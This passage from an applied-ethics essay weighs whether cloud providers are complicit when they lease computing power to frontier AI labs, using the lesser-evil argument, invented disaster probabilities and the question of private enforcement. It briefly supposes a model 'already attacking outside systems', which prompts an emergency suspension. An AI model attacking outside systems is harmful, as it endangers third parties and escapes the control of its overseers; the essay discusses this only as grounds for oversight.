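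In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin accept complicity that is "the only way to achieve some greater good", so they would first ask whether supplying a lab was complicit and then compare it with the alternatives. Some cloud executives might make a similar argument about AI, that if somebody is going to build dangerous models, it is better to supply the lab that takes the most care.

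If the careful lab's precautions are good enough, it does no wrong and its provider needs no excuse. The argument is needed only if even the careful lab takes an unjustified risk. Suppose it does, and suppose a careless lab already has its own machines. This table uses invented probabilities of disaster.

| What happens | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| The provider refuses, and only the careless lab trains | 4% |
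| The provider supplies the careful lab, and the careless lab drops out | 1% |
| The provider supplies the careful lab, and both train | About 5% |
| Both train, and competition makes both hastier | About 7.9% |

The third figure is the chance that at least one lab causes a disaster, 1 − (0.99 × 0.96), assuming the two labs' risks are independent. The fourth is based on the assumption that racing raises the careful lab's risk to 2% and the careless lab's to 6%.

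The same lease can therefore make the world safer or more dangerous. If competition doesn't make the labs hastier, supplying the careful lab lowers the overall risk only if the careless lab has more than about a 24% chance of dropping out. If competition has the effect in the last row, that chance has to be more than about 56%. A provider that relies on the lesser-evil argument should have some reason to think the careless lab will drop out, not just a reason to think its own customer is more careful.

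The careful lab might also help in ways the table leaves out, such as by discovering safety methods that the careless lab copies or by showing regulators that strict precautions are practical. But a provider that counts these benefits should also count the possibility that the careful lab's discoveries make the careless lab's models more powerful.

Lepora and Goodin's argument also depends on the words "the only way". If the careful lab would accept stronger containment as a condition of the lease, leasing to it without that condition isn't the lesser evil, because the provider had a better option. The provider also needs to keep checking whether the lab is still more careful than its competitor, since that may change between signing the lease and training the model, particularly if the lab has fallen behind.

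Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, predicts that some readers will find this approach too consequentialist, or too willing to judge an act by its results. Someone who thinks frontier development gambles with people's lives might refuse to take part whatever the consequences, just as some doctors would refuse to supervise torture even if a crueller doctor would replace them. An engineer who resigns for this reason deserves respect. It is harder to admire a provider that refuses the careful lab knowing that this will endanger more people, because those people's claim on the provider outweighs its wish to avoid complicity.

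A provider that chooses the lesser evil has still helped with an evil. It should be able to tell the people it has put at risk why it did so and what it did to reduce the danger. A company that calls its lease regrettable but necessary, and then never asks the lab another question, is probably motivated only by the revenue.

### Competitors, private regulators and sudden withdrawal

The control view is demanding for companies that compete with the labs they supply. Besides checking for clear grounds and an outside evaluator, it is useful to ask whether the provider holds its own models to the same standard. If Google suspended a lab for lacking an independent check that Google's own training runs also lacked, the lab would have good reason to suspect Google's motives.

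A conflict of interest also doesn't remove the provider's duty. A surgeon who notices that a rival is operating drunk should report it even though she may gain some of his patients. She should give the hospital her evidence and, if there is time, let someone else decide what to do. A provider should do the same. But if a model is already attacking outside systems, the provider may have to suspend the cluster first and let the evaluator review that decision the next day.

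A more fundamental objection is that providers lack legitimacy. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish *power*, the capacity to bring about what one intends, from *legitimacy*, which concerns whether an action is rightful under a society's norms. A cloud provider can have a lot of power without having been given a regulator's authority. Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as enforcers within a system of AI regulation, in which a public body can make the rules.

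A company doesn't need public authority to stop helping with something dangerous. A car-hire firm, for example, can refuse to rent to a drunk driver. But there are usually other car-hire firms, while a lab that loses its computing cluster may be unable to find another. When a provider is harder to replace, its refusal can achieve more, but it also more closely resembles a ban. Being indispensable therefore strengthens both the provider's duty to act and the objection to letting a private company do so.

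This is another reason to keep the grounds for suspension narrow. If a competent regulator can respond in time, a provider should take its evidence there first.

Suspending a cluster can also hurt innocent people, such as patients whose hospital uses one of the lab's older models to read scans. Under the United Nations commentary, companies should consider credible assessments of the harm that leaving might do. For a cloud provider, the best response is usually to stop the dangerous training but keep the older models running. Providers can sometimes withdraw only some services, as Microsoft did with an Israeli defence ministry unit in 2025.

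If the lab can move its work freely between chips, the lease would have to specify which training run must stop, and the lab would have to prove that the run had stopped. If the lab couldn't or wouldn't prove this, the provider might have to suspend all of the lab's service. Whether it should do so would depend on whether the model threatened more people than the loss of service did.

The two kinds of withdrawal also need different timetables. Ninety days' notice is too slow for an uncontained run but may be about right for a hospital that has to find another supplier. A lease could let the provider suspend an uncontained run within hours and still require it to keep the older models available for several months after deciding to leave.
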